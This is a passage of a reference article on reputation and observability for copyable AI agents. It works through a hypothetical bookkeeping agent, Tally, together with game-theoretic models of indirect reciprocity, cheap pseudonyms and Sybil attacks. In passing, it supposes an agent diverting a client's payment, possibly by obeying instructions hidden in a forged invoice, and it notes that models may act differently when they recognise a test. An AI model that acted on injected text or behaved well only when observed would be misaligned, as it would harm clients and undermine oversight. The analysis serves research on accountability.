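# Reputation and observability of AI agents that can be copied

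## What reputation, observability and copying mean for AI agents

Reputation is a record or shared opinion of past conduct that others use to decide how to treat someone. It lets strangers trade and cooperate where a lawsuit would cost more than the deal is worth, and online marketplaces have relied on it since the 1990s. A new case is the AI agent, a language model that has instructions, tools and usually a memory, and acts towards a goal with limited supervision. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026), a paper sceptical of reputation for such agents, lists booking travel, negotiating contracts and managing investments among the jobs people already give them. Because an agent is software, whoever runs it can copy it in seconds, rebuild it under the same name, or move it to a place where nobody has heard of it.

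Agents already meet strangers' agents in large numbers. *Agents of Chaos* reports that Moltbook, a Reddit-style platform open only to AI agents, gained 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks, though the number of active agents may be much smaller. In February 2026 the US standards institute NIST announced an initiative on AI agents, with agent identity as a priority.

### A bookkeeping agent and the chain from act to consequence

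Suppose a small company offers a bookkeeping agent under the name Tally, and other people's agents hire it. For example, a café's purchasing agent sends it a month of invoices, and Tally matches them to deliveries and pays the suppliers. The company is Tally's operator, the person or organisation that runs an agent and that others could hold responsible for it. Over six months Tally completes 400 jobs correctly and its marketplace rating rises. Then, on a job for a florist, it sends $9,000 meant for a flower wholesaler to an unrelated account. The operator may have told it to do this, or may have switched to a different model shortly before, or Tally may have followed instructions hidden in a forged invoice.

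For the diverted payment to have any effect on later conduct, six things have to happen. Someone has to see it, to begin with. Observability is the degree to which parties outside an interaction can learn what an agent did in it, and here it is poor: the florist's books show a paid invoice, and nobody suspects anything until the wholesaler complains weeks later. (Theorists have worked out how much conduct others must see before cooperation pays.)

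Someone then has to attribute the observed act, which means linking it to a particular running copy, a particular build of the agent, or an operator. The florist's own agent may have passed on a wrong account number. Tally may also be several agents under one name. Hu and colleagues point out that a single agent identity can conceal an orchestrating program that hands tasks to sub-agents running on different models.

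The act also has to count as wrong under some norm, a shared rule about which conduct is good and how to respond to bad conduct. Theft clearly counts as wrong, but it is less clear what clients should think of a bookkeeping agent that pays suppliers late to keep its client's cash in the bank. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that deal across organisations, recommends that contracts or platform terms spell out acceptable agent behaviour, so that deployers can design for it and arbitrators have a standard to apply.

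Next, somebody has to record it where others can find it. People do this inconsistently. *The Digitization of Word of Mouth* (Dellarocas, 2003) reports five months of eBay data in which buyers rated sellers after 52.1% of transactions, and 99.1% of those ratings were positive. The second number is hard to interpret because sellers may have behaved well, or unhappy buyers may have feared a bad rating in return.

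The next partner has to consult the record and act on it. This matters more online than in a village, because most online dealings are one-offs. In the same data, 89% of buyer-seller pairs traded only once. The florist will probably never hire Tally again, but that loses the operator only one small client. Any serious loss has to come from third parties who read about the florist. Biologists call the positive version of this indirect reciprocity. *Talk Judge Cooperate*, a study of gossip among language-model agents, describes it as "I help you because you helped others". It requires a way for agents to judge partners they have never met.

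Finally, the loss has to fall on someone who can change the conduct. If clients leave Tally, its operator can correct the instructions, go back to the old model or stop stealing. But their leaving has no effect on an operator who has already closed the account and taken the money.

Hu and colleagues draw much the same chain as a closed loop, in which conduct feeds a record, the record affects who gets hired, and hiring produces more conduct. They derive eight preconditions for it from work in biology, economics and computer science:

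- an identity that persists
- behaviour steady enough for the past to predict the future
- repeated dealings
- memory, both in the agent and in the community
- observability
- sensitivity to sanctions
- identities that are costly to create
- onlookers who learn from what happens to others

In their view people meet these conditions more or less automatically because they have bodies, and language-model agents do not meet them.

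### Informing partners and deterring misconduct

Reputation informs partners about what they are likely to get, and it deters misconduct because those who misbehave lose future business. Economists separate these two functions by what the buyer cannot see. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008), a survey of the theory, uses the term hidden information for cases where, for example, a consultant is clever or not and clients gradually find out which. In cases of hidden action, the consultant can work hard or slack off, and works hard only because clients would otherwise stay away. The survey's example of information without deterrence is the film *Gigli*, whose bad reviews helped people decide not to watch it but could not improve it because it was already finished.

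A natural experiment on eBay shows that reputation can improve sellers' conduct without driving more of them out of the market. Until May 2008, sellers who got a bad rating could retaliate by giving the buyer one, and eBay then removed that option. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed about 15,000 eBay users from July 2006 to July 2009 to study the effect of franker feedback. They measured conduct with separate, anonymous star ratings, which eBay had not changed. Buyers became significantly more satisfied, but sellers did not leave at a higher rate. Klein and colleagues conclude that the change worked mainly through deterrence, with careless sellers staying and taking more care. They add that taking more care was probably a small burden for these sellers compared with what they would have lost by leaving.

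An AI agent may be more like the film than the sellers. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed while the model is in use, so a bad rating does not change them. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined "virtual jail". Someone writes into an agent's context that it has been punished for past misconduct, and the agent produces text that sounds contrite and reformed, but the lesson is lost when the context resets. A record of Tally's errors could still help a client decide whether to hire it, even if the record does not deter Tally from making more.

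A bad rating will not change a model whose weights are fixed, but it can still deter bad behavior if someone chooses differently because of an expected loss. That can be the operator, who reads the ratings and controls everything about the agent, or possibly the agent itself, if it plans ahead. Cecilia Tilli, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, proposes testing agents for accountability, which includes whether an agent assumes that reputation will matter, and an agent could have that property without feeling pain.

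How much we can rely on the operator depends on the deployment. Hu and colleagues describe a progression that they expect the world to follow: today's commercial services mostly have an identifiable operator; as chains of delegation lengthen, the human at the end takes the blame for things they barely controlled; and some agents, such as abandoned ones that are still running, have no one behind them. Where there is still an identifiable operator, the reverse of the *Gigli* case is also possible. If Tally's operator changes models, the old ratings are little guide to how the new one will behave, but an operator who fears losing those ratings has a good reason to test the new model before letting it pay anyone.

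### What a record can attach to

When the florist posts a complaint about Tally, it is not obvious what the complaint applies to. Hu and colleagues divide an agent into six parts: the model's weights, the code that organises its steps, its stored memory, its instructions, its access to tools, and the context of the current run. An operator can change any one of these without changing the others. The weights alone do little to identify an agent, because most of the products in the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of deployed agents, run on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini). Tally and its main competitor may well share a model and differ only in their instructions and tools.

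A record could attach to an instance, a configuration, a registered identity or the operator. An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own context. A configuration is the set of parts that determine how the agent behaves: weights, instructions, tools, memory and the code that connects them. A registered identity is the name, key, account or token by which others know the agent, whatever configuration runs behind it.

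| The complaint attaches to | In the example | Whom or what it affects | How to escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | The copy that handled the florist's invoices | That copy, which probably stopped running when the job ended | Start another copy |
| Configuration | Tally's exact build on that day | Every copy of the build, under any name | Change a line of the instructions |
| Registered identity | The marketplace account "Tally" | Whatever runs behind the account next | Open a new account |
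| Operator | The company | Every agent the company runs | Hide behind a shell company |

In most current schemes the complaint counts against the registered identity, because that is what a marketplace can see. This is a weak basis for reputation. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), a survey of agents on blockchains, notes that a registry entry proves that someone created an identity, but not that a distinct operator stands behind it or that the agent does anything. Network engineers have a related problem, because one agent may use several devices and connections at once while several agents share one device. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) therefore calls for an identity model that separates the logical agent from its presence at a given moment, which in effect separates Tally from the copies of Tally now running.

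The obvious remedy is to link the account to the build and the company, so that a complaint about the account reaches all three. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) reviews recent work on verifiable records for agents and concludes that there is still no systematic way to bind together a responsible user, the code that runs and a point of accountability. Philosophers and computer scientists also disagree about whether a name refers to anything stable once every part behind it can change.

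### Copying, replacement and mobility

Copying lets an operator run the same configuration under many names. Tally's operator might also sell the identical build as Abacus and as Penny Books. The florist's complaint lowers only Tally's rating, so clients of the other two learn nothing from it, although they are hiring the same agent. The operator can use several names at once to vouch for one another (a Sybil attack), or use them in turn, dropping each when its record goes bad (whitewashing). Outsiders can also copy an agent. Hu and colleagues describe "fork laundering", in which an outsider reproduces a trusted agent by querying it many times, modifies the copy and trades on its resemblance to the original.

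Copying causes problems for reputation when the copies look unrelated. Copies that share a name do no harm to its record. A thousand instances working as Tally build up Tally's record a thousand times faster than one would. If outsiders could recognise a configuration wherever it ran, copying would even help them, since one diverted payment would be a warning about every copy.

In the opposite case, replacement, a different configuration runs under the same name. After job 400 the operator moves Tally to a cheaper model, and clients still rely on a record of 400 good jobs done by a different build. Model providers routinely update their models without notice, so an agent can change without bad intent or any action by its operator. Replacement can also be deliberate. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that those who deploy agents might claim to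 run one kind of agent while running another. Replacement distorts bad records as well as good ones. If the operator repairs the fault, the florist's complaint stays on the repaired agent's record.

Mobility means that an agent moves to a market without access to its record. The agent can keep the same build and name. If Tally closes its account on one marketplace and opens one on another that does not exchange ratings with the first, it starts again as a newcomer. Even an honest agent that moves this way loses credit for its 400 good jobs. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* lists reputation across such moves between domains among the problems that are not fully addressed.

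An operator who wants to escape a bad record can close an agent's account, edit its instructions and reopen elsewhere under a new name, all in one afternoon. The operator can copy or replace the agent by duplicating or changing some files, and move it by opening another account. Each of these steps is hard for a person. People keep the same face and voice, and taking a new identity means moving away, forging documents and giving up everyone who would vouch for them. A stranger also can't take a person's place without friends and colleagues noticing.

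The contrast is weaker online, where names were easy to replace long before there were AI agents. Dellarocas described traders who built up a good reputation, exploited it by cheating and came back under a new name. Those traders still had limited time, and the law could sometimes find them. Hammond and colleagues note that developers can spread the cost of training a model over millions of instances, which removes the limit on time. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) stresses that an agent has no body and is not a legal person that anyone could hold liable. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic study of agent markets, concludes that where anyone can register an identity without approval, a controller can abandon an agent and replace it cheaply, with little consequence, whereas an ordinary trader who cheats may face lawsuits, contractual penalties and exclusion. That conclusion depends on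 nobody knowing who the controller is. If a marketplace has verified the company behind Tally and holds it responsible for all its agents, the company gains very little from a new name.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Formal models can show what would follow if agents and operators had certain aims and information, but not whether real ones have them. Conceptual arguments can expose assumptions, such as that a name goes with a stable character, but are a poor way to estimate how often those assumptions fail. Experiments come closest to showing causes because they can change one thing at a time, such as whether agents see each other's records. Their results may not carry over to real deployments, though. Tilli, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that language models react strongly to how a game is framed, have probably seen the classic games in training,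 and may behave differently when they recognise a test. Field studies examine real cheating with real stakes. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), which examined registries built on ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for agent identity and reputation, found that most registered identities were placeholders and that rating manipulation was widespread on all three blockchains it covered. But a registry is a poor place to look for operators who cheated and came back unrecognised, since their new names show no record of cheating. Proposals describe what someone could build. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, for example, recommends giving counterparties access to an agent's history, and says that this depends on persistent identity because agents could otherwise re-enter under a new one. Only a trial with real money at stake could settle whether such a scheme would stop Tally's operator.

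## Theory: how much conduct must be seen for reputation to work

Most theories of reputation among strangers start from the donation game. In each round two players meet, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor can help, which lowers the donor's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by a larger amount b, or refuse, which leaves both payoffs unchanged. Game theorists call helping "cooperation" and refusing "defection". Both players then move on to other partners, so the recipient cannot repay the donor.

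Suppose Tally, the bookkeeping agent, can confirm an account number with the supplier before it pays an invoice. The check takes time and computing worth 1 unit to Tally's operator, and saves the client 5 units on average. Everyone would be better off if all agents took such care. But if the client is unlikely to return, an operator who cares only about profit will skip the check. Reputation helps only if Tally's later rewards depend on how it treated this client. In the game, those rewards are help from other players, and for Tally they would be new business.

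### The chance of knowing a partner's record

Nowak and Sigmund (1998) found that cooperation can survive only if the probability q of knowing a recipient's reputation exceeds c/b, the ratio of the cost of helping to its benefit. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose nearly everyone helps unless they know that the recipient has a bad record. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a player who follows this rule gains b − c. A player who always refuses avoids the cost but receives b only from donors who don't know the record, for an average gain of (1 − q)b. Following the rule is better when b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b.

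With b = 5 and c = 1, donors need to know the record more than 20% of the time. If the check saves the client only 2, they need to know it more than half the time. Patchy records can therefore sustain care only when b is much larger than c.

For an AI agent, q depends on several steps between an act and its consequence. Suppose each of four steps happens 80% of the time: somebody notices a bad act, traces it to the right agent and records it, and the next partner looks up the record. If these chances are independent, q is about 41%, which is enough for reputation to work when b = 5 but not when b = 2.

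The same ratio applies to repeat business. Nowak and Sigmund (2007), in *How Populations Cohere*, explain that when the same two players keep meeting, cooperation can hold if the probability of another round exceeds c/b. In the eBay data described earlier, only about 11% of pairs traded again, which is too low even when b = 5. Public records can make up for the lack of repeat trade if players are not anonymous.

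An average value of q can be misleading. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2015), in *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*, model both public interactions, which others are likely to observe, and private ones, which they are less likely to observe. An agent that can tell the two apart has a reason to behave well only in public. Tally's operator, for example, could skip the check for clients who never post reviews.

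### Rules for judging conduct

Nowak and Sigmund's early models used a rule called image scoring. Every player starts at 0, gains a point for helping and loses a point for refusing, and donors help recipients whose score is high enough. A refusal lowers the score no matter who was refused, so the agent Tally loses as much by turning away a known cheat as by turning away an honest client. Its operator therefore has a reason to let it serve the cheat, and if every operator reasons this way, cheats always get help. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026), later theorists showed that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once players sometimes fail to help by mistake. A marketplace that ranks agents by the share of requests they accept also penalizes them for refusing cheats.

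The remedy is to consider the recipient's reputation as well. The table shows how four rules assess a donor in good standing who meets a recipient with a bad record. Under all four, helping a good recipient counts as good and refusing one counts as bad.

| Rule | Donor refuses the bad recipient | Donor helps the bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Bad | Good |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
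| Stern judging | Good | Bad |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

Theorists call rules like these norms. If reputations are either good or bad, and a verdict can depend on the act and on both players' reputations, there are 256 possible rules for assigning them. Combining these with 16 rules about whom to help gives 4,096 strategies. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa analysed all of them, and Nowak and Sigmund report that only eight lead to cooperation and are evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few newcomers who play differently cannot do better and spread.

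Simple standing and stern judging both belong to these "leading eight". Under all eight, a good donor can refuse a bad recipient without losing reputation, which fixes the flaw in image scoring. They differ on whether some other acts towards bad recipients, such as helping them, count as good.

Image scoring still has the advantages of being simple and relying only on what the donor did, so nobody can corrupt it by lying about the recipient. Nowak and Sigmund also cite an experiment in which people followed image scoring rather than the standing rule.

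### When observers disagree

The leading eight norms can withstand occasional errors as long as everyone shares the same verdicts. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) describes them as fully cooperative, meaning that cooperation approaches 100% when everyone adopts one of them. Errors become a problem when each observer keeps a separate record.

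*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) simulated players who each kept a private list of who was good and who was bad. Helping gave the recipient b = 5 and took c = 1 from the donor. Each onlooker had a 90% chance of learning what a donor did, and a 5% chance of misreading it. Players could follow one of the leading eight strategies, help everyone or help nobody, and over time they tended to copy players who earned more.

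Players used four of the leading eight strategies, including simple standing and stern judging, less than 1% of the time. A fifth strategy survived, but its followers came to regard everyone as bad and never helped. Only the other three supported any cooperation, and the rate typically stayed below 70%.

A single mistake about one agent can lead to many more disagreements. Suppose one agent wrongly believes that Tally cheats, and refuses to help it. Onlookers who think well of Tally think the refusal is unjust and mark the refusing agent as bad, while any who share the mistake see nothing wrong. The onlookers now disagree about two agents instead of one, and will disagree about how to judge the next dealings of both. Under stern judging, the reputations in the simulation eventually became random.

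Onlookers in this simulation saw 90% of acts, well above the game's simple threshold of 20% for knowing a reputation, but cooperation mostly failed because it also needs observers to agree. Hilbe and colleagues left gossip out of their model and suggest that players who share and discuss information might do much better. For AI agents, this is an argument for a common record over separate private memories, although a common record also spreads a false report to everybody. Finer grades of reputation may help too. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023) argues that they can keep cooperation stable when information is imperfect.

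### Self-interested agents that plan ahead

Players in evolutionary models copy whatever has worked. In *Talk Judge Cooperate*, Shuhui Zhu and colleagues instead work out what self-interested agents would do if they planned ahead. Their players alternate between donor and recipient and never meet the same partner twice. The discount factor γ is the weight a player gives to a payoff one round later. With γ = 0.9, for example, a benefit of 5 in the next round is worth 4.5 now. Zhu and colleagues look for equilibria, sets of strategies in which no player could gain by being the only one to switch, whatever has happened so far.

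If the game has a known last round, the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect throughout. The last donor has nothing to lose by refusing. The donor in the round before knows this and so has no reason to give either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This is true even if everyone can see all past conduct. An agent with a fixed shutdown date would face the same problem, unless its operator cares about what happens afterwards.

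In the next model, the game never ends and monitoring is private, meaning that only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did. The paper again concludes that everyone defects, because the donor's future partners won't know what the donor did. The proof assumes that pairs never meet again and that everyone else responds only to public information.

Cooperation can survive without a public record if those assumptions fail. Economists had studied this earlier as community enforcement, and *Stern-Judging*, a 2006 paper on the norm of that name, credits Robert Sugden and Michihiro Kandori. In 1992 Kandori analysed a fixed population whose members know only their own past dealings. Anyone who has been cheated starts to cheat everyone else, so defection spreads until it reaches the original cheat. Players who are patient enough will cooperate to avoid starting this. But one mistake can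 end cooperation throughout the community, and in a large population the punishment takes a long time to arrive. Kandori also studied communities whose members carry visible labels, which let others direct punishment at the guilty.

Zhu and colleagues prove that cooperation is possible under public monitoring, where everyone sees every act, if γ is at least c/b. Suppose everyone helps until somebody refuses, after which nobody ever helps again. A donor who helps loses c now, gains b in the next round, loses c in the one after, and so on. These payoffs are worth (γb − c)/(1 − γ²) today. A donor who refuses gets 0 in every round, so helping is at least as good whenever γb ≥ c.

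With c = 1, γ has to be at least 0.2 when b = 5 and at least 0.5 when b = 2. An agent with γ = 0.4 meets only the first threshold. Helping is worth about 1.19 to it when b = 5 and about −0.24 when b = 2, so it would do valuable jobs carefully and cheat on less valuable ones.

Full public monitoring is rare, so the paper also analyzes gossip, where only the recipient sees what the donor did and then broadcasts a message about it to everyone. The threshold is again γ ≥ c/b, provided that recipients tell the truth. In this equilibrium a recipient's payoff does not depend on the message, so recipients have no incentive either to lie or to be honest. A small bribe could stop them from reporting honestly, as could fear of retaliation, which may have kept eBay buyers from complaining.

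The printed proof for gossip also has a gap, caused by the same fault as in image scoring. In its strategy, donors refuse anyone with a report of defection, and recipients report only whether the donor helped. An agent that refuses a known defector therefore gets a bad report and loses all future help. If γ is above c/b, the agent would do better to help the defector, so the threat of punishment is not credible. Reports that included whether a refusal was justified, as simple standing requires, would remove this incentive.

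Even with public monitoring or honest gossip, universal defection remains an equilibrium. If nobody acts on the records, an agent gains nothing by earning a good one. Meeting the threshold therefore makes cooperation possible without making it likely. A marketplace could publish a perfect history of every agent and see no change in conduct, because each operator expects the others to ignore it. (Zhu and colleagues also tested which outcome language-model agents reach, and those experiments come later.)

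### Identities that do not last

The argument so far assumes that a player keeps one identity for the whole game. The following extension to involuntary replacement is this reference's own derivation, not a published result.

In the endless game with public monitoring, suppose that each identity survives from one round to the next with probability s. Otherwise something outside the operator's control, such as a marketplace closing, ends the identity and erases its record. Assume that this risk is the same for good and bad agents, and that the operator's later earnings under another identity do not depend on the old record.

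A good record then brings a reward in the next round only if the identity still exists. Each future payoff that depends on the record shrinks by a factor of s as well as γ, so γs replaces γ in the earlier calculation. The gain from helping becomes (γsb − c)/(1 − (γs)²), and cooperation is possible if γs ≥ c/b. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, s must be at least 0.22 when b = 5 and at least 0.56 when b = 2. Nowak and Sigmund similarly include discounting in the probability of another round when they model repeated dealings between the same two players.

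A round is the time between one job and the next, so busy agents have a high s. If Tally lost its record once every 400 jobs, s would be about 0.998 and the operator's incentives would hardly change. But if the record is attached to one running copy, and that copy stops when the job ends, s is close to 0, and no amount of patience makes up for that. This is a reason to attach records to accounts or operators, which last longer.

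The same method shows how often the community must catch a defection, which differs from q, the chance that a partner knows the record at all. In *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, Kim and Murase (2025) study cases where others observe a donor's acts only some of the time, and warn that gaps in information can undermine cooperation.

Suppose the community notices each defection with probability d and nobody makes false accusations. An agent whose defection is noticed gets no more help under that identity. Otherwise, it keeps its good record. Let x = γs. An agent with a good record that is about to be a recipient can expect (b − xc)/(1 − x²) from then on. Defecting puts this at risk, so helping is worthwhile if dx(b − xc)/(1 − x²) ≥ c. The table gives the lowest detection rate that satisfies this condition when γ = 0.9.

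| Chance that an identity survives each round | b = 5, c = 1 | b = 2, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 19% |
| 60% | 29% | 90% |

If identities last, catching one defection in twenty can be enough to deter defection, because an agent reported even once loses help far into the future. If identities are short-lived, the community has to catch a much larger share. Low detection rates are enough only if punishment is permanent, which would do serious harm in practice if some accusations were false. They also require that operators can't choose when to replace an identity, since an operator who can drop a name after getting caught has much less to lose.

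### Learning what a reputation means

Most of these models assign every player the same norm. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) points out that norms vary from person to person in experiments. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, is one way to test whether agents can arrive at a shared norm on their own.

In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) trained ten simple learning agents on a version of the game. A central judge labelled each agent 0 or 1 according to stern judging, but the agents had to learn what the labels meant. With b = 5 and c = 1, an evolutionary model predicts up to about 70% cooperation, but the learners did hardly any better than under a useless norm that labels everyone 0. Even with b = 10, they reached only about 40%.

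This is partly because universal defection is still an equilibrium. Agents also behave erratically early in training, so labels are poor predictors of what a partner will do, and agents learn to ignore them. When the researchers fixed two of the ten agents to help only partners labelled 1, the other eight reliably learned to do the same.

Helping only partners labelled 0 would work just as well as helping only those labelled 1, if everyone did it. This became a problem when the researchers tried another remedy, which was to reward each agent partly for how well its strategy would do against a copy of itself. Cooperation rose to 75% at most, because some agents treated 1 as the good label and others treated 0 that way.

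The task was harder when there was no central judge and agents had to learn to assign labels as well as use them. Giving half the population a fixed strategy produced only 30% cooperation among the learners. Adding the reward for doing well against a copy of oneself raised it to 80%. In that setting the agents usually settled on image scoring, despite its weakness in theory.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had more success with a method called LR2. They placed 400 agents on a grid, where each learned how to act towards its four neighbours and how to rate them. In a hard version of the dilemma, cooperation reached 98%, compared with 0% when agents could see ratings but the ratings did not affect their rewards. In a milder version, seeing the ratings was enough to produce 95% cooperation. Part of this result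 is built into LR2's training, because a bad rating directly reduces the reward an agent learns from. LR2 worked best when agents gave moderate weight to agreeing with their neighbours' ratings.

Joining a community that already has a norm may be easier than founding one. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026), a single learner joined populations that already followed versions of simple standing or stern judging. The learner used public behaviour to estimate how others respond to reputations, then calculated how its own acts would affect its payoff through those responses. It reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation with no extra rewards and no built-in knowledge of which signal meant "good". Standard learning methods and LR2 failed wherever the right choice depended on context, and ended up responding to everyone in the same way. Language models probably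 have an advantage over all these learners because they were trained on text that shows how people use words like "reliable", but two models could still differ on whether to call a bookkeeper that pays suppliers late reliable.

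## Theory: what cheap identities and copies do to a record

The models so far let an agent lose its name only by accident. Tally's operator can also drop the name on purpose, as soon as a bad rating makes it worthless, and register another for free. When every operator can do this, only good records survive, and an agent with no record may be new or may have recently cheated somebody under another name.

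### Newcomers pay dues

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much cooperation survives when players can freely change names. In their model, many players meet in random pairs each period. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator gets −1. At the end of each period, a fraction α of the players leave for good and new players replace them. Everyone can see each name's past actions, but nobody can tell a newcomer from an old player with a new name.

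If names were permanent, full cooperation would be easy, because players could refuse to cooperate with anyone who broke the rules in the previous period. A cheat would gain 1 in one period and probably lose 2 in the next. But when new names are free, the cheat comes back as a newcomer and loses nothing.

Punishing everybody for one player's defection can restore full cooperation, as in the earlier model where a single refusal ends all help for good. But in a large population somebody will eventually defect by mistake or out of malice, and cooperation will end for everyone. Friedman and Resnick therefore assume that players occasionally make mistakes, and look for arrangements that survive them.

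The best arrangement they find makes newcomers accept worse treatment at first. Veterans with clean records cooperate with each other. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes defects. After one period of this, the newcomer counts as a veteran. A veteran who cheats and changes names has to go through the newcomer period again.

The dues must at least cancel the gain from cheating, which is 1. The cheat is still in the game next period with probability 1 − α, as a newcomer. If it meets a veteran who collects dues, it loses 2 compared with what a veteran would get. If it meets another newcomer, it loses 1 because it can no longer collect dues. When veterans collect with probability q, the expected loss is (1 − α)(2 − α)q, so q must be at least 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)).

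Suppose players stay for ten periods on average, so that α is 0.1. Veterans then need to collect dues in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. A newcomer's first period is worth about −0.05, and a veteran's period about 1.06. The average payoff across all players is 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95, compared with 1 under permanent names. With free names, this population loses about 5% of the benefits of cooperation, and most of the loss falls on honest newcomers.

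The loss from free names is about 1% if 2% of players leave each period and 11% if 20% do, so free names do more harm in a market where agents come and go quickly than in one where they stay.

Friedman and Resnick also prove that no other equilibrium does noticeably better if the population is large compared with the error rate and fewer than 30% of players leave each period. Any arrangement has to make veterans better off than newcomers, or veterans would cheat and start again. The most efficient way to create that gap is for veterans to defect against newcomers, because part of what the newcomers lose goes to the veterans. Having newcomers start with small deals and work up to larger ones is less efficient, because nobody gets the value of the larger deals they miss.

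Dues were already common online when the paper came out. Some eBay sellers shipped to established buyers at once but waited for a new buyer's check to clear. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send cards first, at the risk of getting none back. A new bookkeeping agent might likewise have to work at a discount or wait a month for its fee.

In the model, cheating always brings the same small gain. Tally's operator took $9,000 in one job, and a few weeks of discounted work would not cancel that. Dues that did cancel it would keep out most honest newcomers. (A later section works out when it pays to build up a good record and then abandon it.)

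### Entry fees and irreplaceable pseudonyms

A marketplace could instead charge for each new name. If it shares the money among existing players, the fee transfers wealth without destroying any. But people who expect to stay briefly won't earn the fee back, and the payouts would encourage others to stay just to collect them. If the marketplace keeps the money, that incentive disappears, but the fee still keeps some honest players away.

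A single fee also has to work for both rich and poor operators. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, a dollar matters a hundred times less to wealthy players than to poor ones, and players again stay for ten periods on average. To stop a wealthy player from cheating and re-entering, a fee would have to lower that player's payoff by about 1.1. The same fee would lower a poor player's payoff by about 111, when a lifetime of cooperation is worth 10. A fee that poor players could afford would not deter wealthy ones. Similarly, a fee large enough to deter a big company that runs AI agents could shut out a hobbyist.

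An operator could instead post a deposit that it forfeits after misconduct. Friedman and Resnick point out that someone must then have the authority to decide what counts as misconduct, which a plain fee doesn't require.

They prefer a third remedy, a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once in each "arena", such as one auction site or a set of support groups. Using one is optional, but other players treat anyone without one as a probable cheat. In the model, this restores almost full cooperation without making anyone pay to enter, since the only punishments left are for mistakes.

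The pseudonym can also stay private, even from the intermediary that certifies it. In a paper version, an applicant writes a new name on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name. The intermediary checks that the applicant has never applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies that signature onto the sheet inside. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature does the same with electronic messages.

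A broad arena makes a bad record follow its owner to more places, but it also links activities that people may have good reasons to keep apart. Friedman and Resnick give the example of someone who sells both sex toys and children's toys.

The rule has to limit each person or company to one pseudonym. A limit of one per agent would achieve little, because an operator can make another agent by copying the first. If the company behind Tally also sells the same build under the names Abacus and Penny Books, all three would have to trade under the company's one pseudonym.

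### Telling one operator from many

An intermediary that issues one name per person must be able to tell people apart. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether computers on an open network could do this without a central authority. The problem arose in systems that store copies of a file on several strangers' machines in case one fails or cheats, a precaution that is useless if one person is posing as all the strangers.

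Without an authority, a computer can test strangers itself or rely on what others report about them. A test has to be a task that one machine could not do twice at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a minute. But if the test is easy enough for a laptop to pass, an attacker with 10,000 times a laptop's computing power can pose as 10,000 laptops. All the tests also have to happen at the same time. Otherwise even a weak machine can pass them one after another, each under a new name.

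Vouching has similar weaknesses. Suppose the network admits anyone whom ten existing members vouch for. Attackers who hold ten names can use them to vouch for any number of others. A single attacker with only a laptop can also get in many times if honest members run their tests at different times. For example, the attacker can divide 1,000 honest members into 100 groups of ten and take each group's tests under a different name, gaining 100 names.

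Douceur concludes that the network can keep identities distinct only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone else at the same time, and an identity needs more vouchers than there are attackers. No large network meets these conditions.

The florist needs to know how many operators are behind a group of AI agents, and puzzles of this kind can't show that. A thousand copies of Tally on a thousand rented servers would all pass, even if one operator ran them all, because they are a thousand separate programs.

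A system may depend on an authority that nobody thinks of as one. Douceur notes that systems which identify machines by their internet addresses depend on the organisation that hands out those addresses, and that a change in how it does so could remove the protection without warning. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* observes that a certifier still has to make sure nobody gets two certificates, which in practice takes slow and expensive manual or in-person checks.

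### Scores that fake accounts cannot inflate

If nobody can count the operators behind a set of names, a score shouldn't depend on how many names support an agent. Computer scientists have studied which scores meet this condition. They use a network of links showing who trusts whom, and a reputation function that turns the network into a score for each agent. The function is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of links, not on the agents' names. Counting an agent's positive ratings is symmetric, and so is the standard form of PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages.

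Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric function can withstand Sybil attacks, leaving aside trivial ones such as giving everybody the same score. A stronger version of the theorem, which Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, includes in a set of lecture slides, says that even one fake account can be enough. A network of five agents shows why. Each arrow means "trusts":

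Café → Ledger → Wholesaler ← Tally ← Shill

Ledger is an honest bookkeeping agent that competes with Tally. The café's agent has hired Ledger and trusts it, and Ledger trusts the wholesaler it pays. No honest agent trusts Tally. Tally's operator has registered a fake account, Shill, which declares that it trusts Tally. The operator has also made Tally declare that it trusts the wholesaler.

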